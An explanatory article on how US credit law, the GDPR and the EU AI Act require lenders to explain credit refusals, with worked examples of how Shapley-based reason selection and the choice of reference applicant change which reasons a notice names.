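Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, and people in the European Union have a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. These laws require explanations to be correct and, to a degree, complete, but they leave lenders a lot of freedom in choosing which reasons to give.

### The reasons a US lender must give

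The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending. Under amendments from 1976, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an *adverse action notice* stating the principal reasons. The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for. Even an informal answer can require a notice. For example, the CFPB treats it as a refusal if a lender looks at someone's details and tells them that it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy.

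The notices have two purposes, according to Shanklin and colleagues. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves, and it wanted applicants to learn where they fell short so they could improve their applications or correct errors. A false reason defeats both purposes.

The CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out any principal reason. It also may not just state that the applicant's score was too low, or tick the nearest reason on a standard form. Appendix C to the regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, gives the example of a lender that considers only bank references. Its notice should give the reason as "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

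These rules require an explanation to be correct, but it has to be complete only about the main reasons. They also encourage brevity, since the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help. A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can truthfully name income as a reason without saying what income would have been enough.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

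In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB published guidance confirming that lenders must give applicants accurate reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. It withdrew this guidance in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the withdrawal did not affect the statute or the official interpretation, so lenders still have this duty.

A new rule, in force since 21 July 2026, changed what an applicant can do with the reasons. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the rule eliminates the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantaged a protected group. The test had been in Regulation B since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). KPMG notes that the rule keeps the ban on *disparate treatment*, so lenders still may not treat applicants differently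 because of their race or sex.

The CFPB argues that the ECOA never authorised the effects test, while the NCLC argues that 50 years of decisions by Congress, courts and regulators support it. In Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, Brad Lipton, a former senior CFPB official, calls the rule an invitation to discriminate and suggests that courts may reject it.

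The change makes a model's internal steps more important. One model might penalise universities with mostly female students, while another, as in the earlier example, might use the university to estimate sex and then penalise women. Under the effects test, an applicant could have challenged either model because of its results. Now a claim under the ECOA has to show disparate treatment, which is much easier to argue against the model that estimates sex. But the applicant couldn't tell from the notice which model the lender used, because it could name the university in either case and lenders don't have to explain how a factor counted.

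### A notice that omits the most useful reasons

Even an honest lender has to decide which reasons are the principal ones. Shanklin and colleagues examine a method by Nair and other researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. The method groups related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history. It then calculates a baseline Shapley value (B-Shap) for each factor. Like SHAP, B-Shap averages a factor's effect over the possible orders of the factors, but it compares the applicant with one approved reference applicant. The factors with the largest values become the reasons in the notice.

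The method measures risk in log-odds. If p is the probability of default, the log-odds are

ln( p / (1 − p) )

In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's credit limit) raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency (late payments) adds 3, and inquiries (recent credit checks by lenders) add 2.5. B-Shap assigns the full 4 to whichever of the first two factors comes later in an order, so each gets 2 on average.

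To see what this means for an applicant, suppose that the applicant's log-odds are 1.5, a default risk of 82%, and that the bank refuses anyone above 10%:

| Factor | B-Shap value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 8% |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 8% |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 18% |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 27% |

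A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. Correcting either of them alone would not get the applicant the loan, but correcting either of the omitted factors would. If the bank's record of the applicant's utilisation were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone is only a partial solution. It would put the short credit history and high utilisation first, but correcting both lowers the log-odds by only 4, because correcting one already removes their joint effect. Correcting delinquency and inquiries lowers the log-odds by 5.5, and correcting utilisation and delinquency by 7. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, the ranking would also leave out both, because correcting only one leaves the penalty in place.

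Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law does not specify which of these approaches to use. One reason to use B-Shap is that it divides a joint effect among the factors instead of counting it twice. But the notice is also supposed to help applicants find errors and improve their applications, which is a reason to name the factors whose correction would help most. In this example, the bank could avoid the choice by naming all four factors, which the CFPB's guidance on length allows, but it would still have to choose if its model used 30.

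A good faithfulness score would not be enough either. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, among notices of the same length, the ones B-Shap selects always score highest on a version of faithfulness correlation. A bank that used B-Shap and reported this score would therefore show only that it had followed the method.

### The choice of reference applicant

The main reason for a refusal can also depend on the approved applicant with whom the bank compares the refused one. Suppose that a simple model adds 0.05 to the log-odds for each percentage point of utilisation and 1 for each late payment. The refused applicant uses 80% of their credit limit and has two late payments. These are the B-Shap values for two possible reference applicants:

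| Reference applicant | Utilisation | Late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Very safe (uses 10% of the limit, no late payments) | 3.5 | 2 |
| Barely approved (uses 70% of the limit, no late payments) | 0.5 | 2 |

The refused applicant's main problem is utilisation if the comparison is with the very safe applicant, and late payments if it is with the barely approved one, and both calculations are correct.

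Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice explains why the bank refused an application, and the applicant needs to know how they fell short of the standard, not how they differ from an ideal customer. Nair and others allow such a reference, but their example uses a favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile for each feature.

The official interpretation only partly supports this view. It describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons. One compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people at or slightly above the passing score, as Shanklin and colleagues would prefer. The other uses the average among all applicants. The interpretation also allows other methods. An assessor can therefore criticise a bank for using an ideal customer as its reference, but can't assume that this breaks the law.

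The law settles some of the choices that a bank has to make:

| Choice | What US law requires |
|---|---|
| Which factors may appear | Only those the lender actually considered or scored |
| Whether to omit a principal reason | Never |
| How specific to be | Naming a low score or an internal policy is not enough |
| How many reasons to give | No fixed number, but more than four are unlikely to help |
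| Whether to explain how a factor counted | No duty to do so |
| Which reference applicant to use | Open, with two official examples |
| How to treat joint effects | Open |

### The right to an explanation in the EU

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) clarified this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer's credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

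An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by giving neither the information nor sufficient reasons for withholding it. The court enforcing this decision then asked the CJEU what the company had to disclose. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.

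Sending the person an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The CJEU suggested that a company could instead give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result. The judgment, quoted by datenschutz notizen, also requires the explanation to be concise and easily accessible.

This goes further than the US duty, because the company must explain how it used the data. Telling an applicant only that their income counted against them would be acceptable in a US notice, but probably not an adequate explanation under the GDPR. The words "actually applied" make it risky for a company to rely on a surrogate, which may describe a procedure the company never applied.

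Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that a company that makes this objection must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests of both sides. A country may not make a general rule that excludes trade secrets from the right of access.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*. A person can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision it based on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness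 count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes.

Article 86 requires an explanation of the whole procedure, including what people did. If a loan officer made the final decision, the bank has to explain how the officer used the model's score. A feature attribution for the score would not show this. The article does not mention accuracy, but a false account of the model's role would hardly explain it.

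The right to an explanation has no practical effect yet. Article 86 took effect on 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed parts of the Act, did not change that. But it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For credit models and most other systems that Article 86 covers, those rules start on 2 December 2027. Until they apply, no system counts as high-risk, so nobody has to provide the explanations. The European Commission explained this when it proposed the delay, in a presentation included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025).

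If a private bank puts a credit model into service before the classification rules start, the Act will apply to that model only if its design changes significantly after that date. A bank that makes no such change could therefore avoid Article 86, though not the GDPR.

Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical impact because the GDPR provides a similar right. It may matter most where people make the decision with an AI system's help, since the GDPR right concerns automated decisions.

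The three duties imply different criteria:

| Criterion | US adverse action notice | GDPR after the 2025 ruling | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Factors actually considered or scored | Procedure and principles actually applied | Implied |
| Completeness | All principal reasons | Which personal data the company used, and how | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
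| Compactness | Ideally no more than four reasons | Concise | Not mentioned |
| Clarity | Specific reasons | Intelligible to the person | Clear and meaningful |
| What would change the outcome | No duty to say | Sometimes appropriate | Not mentioned |

None of the three duties expressly requires an explanation to be stable, to indicate how uncertain it is, or to be as accurate for one group as for another. A bank could meet all three without testing for any of these properties.

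### Official standards

Voluntary standards fill some of these gaps. In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, its explanations should be understandable to the people who receive them, and those explanations should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. The fourth principle, *knowledge limits*, is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output. NIST also distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision.

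The international specification ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, describes what different groups, such as developers, regulators and users, may want from an explanation, and which methods can serve those aims at each stage of a system's life. This can help an assessor choose criteria that suit the reader. But the specification does not set a pass mark, such as how often a bank's stated reasons must survive a test, so a claim to follow it is little evidence of the quality of particular explanations.

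### When the bank and the applicant have opposed interests

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that post-hoc explanations cannot serve their legal purpose. They distinguish cooperative from adversarial situations. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer wants to give the doctors who use it helpful explanations. But a bank that refuses a loan has an incentive to give reasons that are hard to contest, because the applicant may use them to challenge the decision.

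This incentive matters more when a decision has more than one correct explanation. Bordt and colleagues argue that in realistic cases, where a model may use dozens or hundreds of features, many different explanations fit the same decision. A bank can choose among them without anyone noticing. For example, a bank that did not want people to dispute its records of late payments could use a very safe customer as the reference applicant. The explanation would then list utilisation first, without the bank having to invent anything.

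They argue that testing does not solve the problem, because an examiner can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision. For example, if the bank tells an applicant that earning €10,000 more would have secured the loan, the examiner can run the model with the higher income. Even if the model then approves the loan, the examiner does not learn why the bank chose this explanation over one that mentions age. An examiner with enough access to test explanations thoroughly could test the decisions for discrimination directly, which would make the explanations redundant.

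Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone unwilling to give banks this discretion should prohibit black-box models for such decisions and require models that are readable by design. Their legal analysis is partly out of date because it concerns a draft of the AI Act in which they found no general duty to explain, but their argument about incentives does not depend on that draft.

One reply is that rules can reduce this discretion. Shanklin and colleagues, who build on this work, show that the purpose of a notice supports some choices over others. A regulator could go further and prescribe the reference applicant, the number of reasons and the treatment of joint effects, so that a bank could no longer pick whichever version suited it. But US law currently leaves most of these choices open, so this reply is a better argument for changing the rules than for defending current practice.

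Applicants know things that examiners don't, so the claim that explanations are redundant is also too strong. If a bank's records overstate someone's credit utilisation, an examiner could find that the model treats everyone alike and still miss the mistake. The applicant would spot it if the notice mentioned utilisation. The bank may welcome the correction, since it would otherwise lose a good customer. Their interests are more clearly opposed when the applicant suspects discrimination, and the objection is much stronger in that case.

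Another reply is that a written reason can later serve as evidence against the bank. This deters false reasons only if a court or regulator can check them against the model. The CJEU's ruling on trade secrets helps by giving authorities access to disputed information, but they would still have to look for reasons that are true but misleadingly selected. Few people will pursue a case that far, especially over a contract worth €10 a month.

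Readable models would make false reasons easier to detect, but banks would still have to choose which reasons to give. Anyone can read the formula in the four-factor example, yet the two ways of ranking the factors produce different notices. Giving the applicant the formula would not satisfy the CJEU either. An assessor should therefore ask every bank, whatever its model, how it selects its reasons, and recalculate a sample of notices using other defensible reference applicants and rankings. If the main reason often changes, the bank should name more of the competing reasons or justify its choice.
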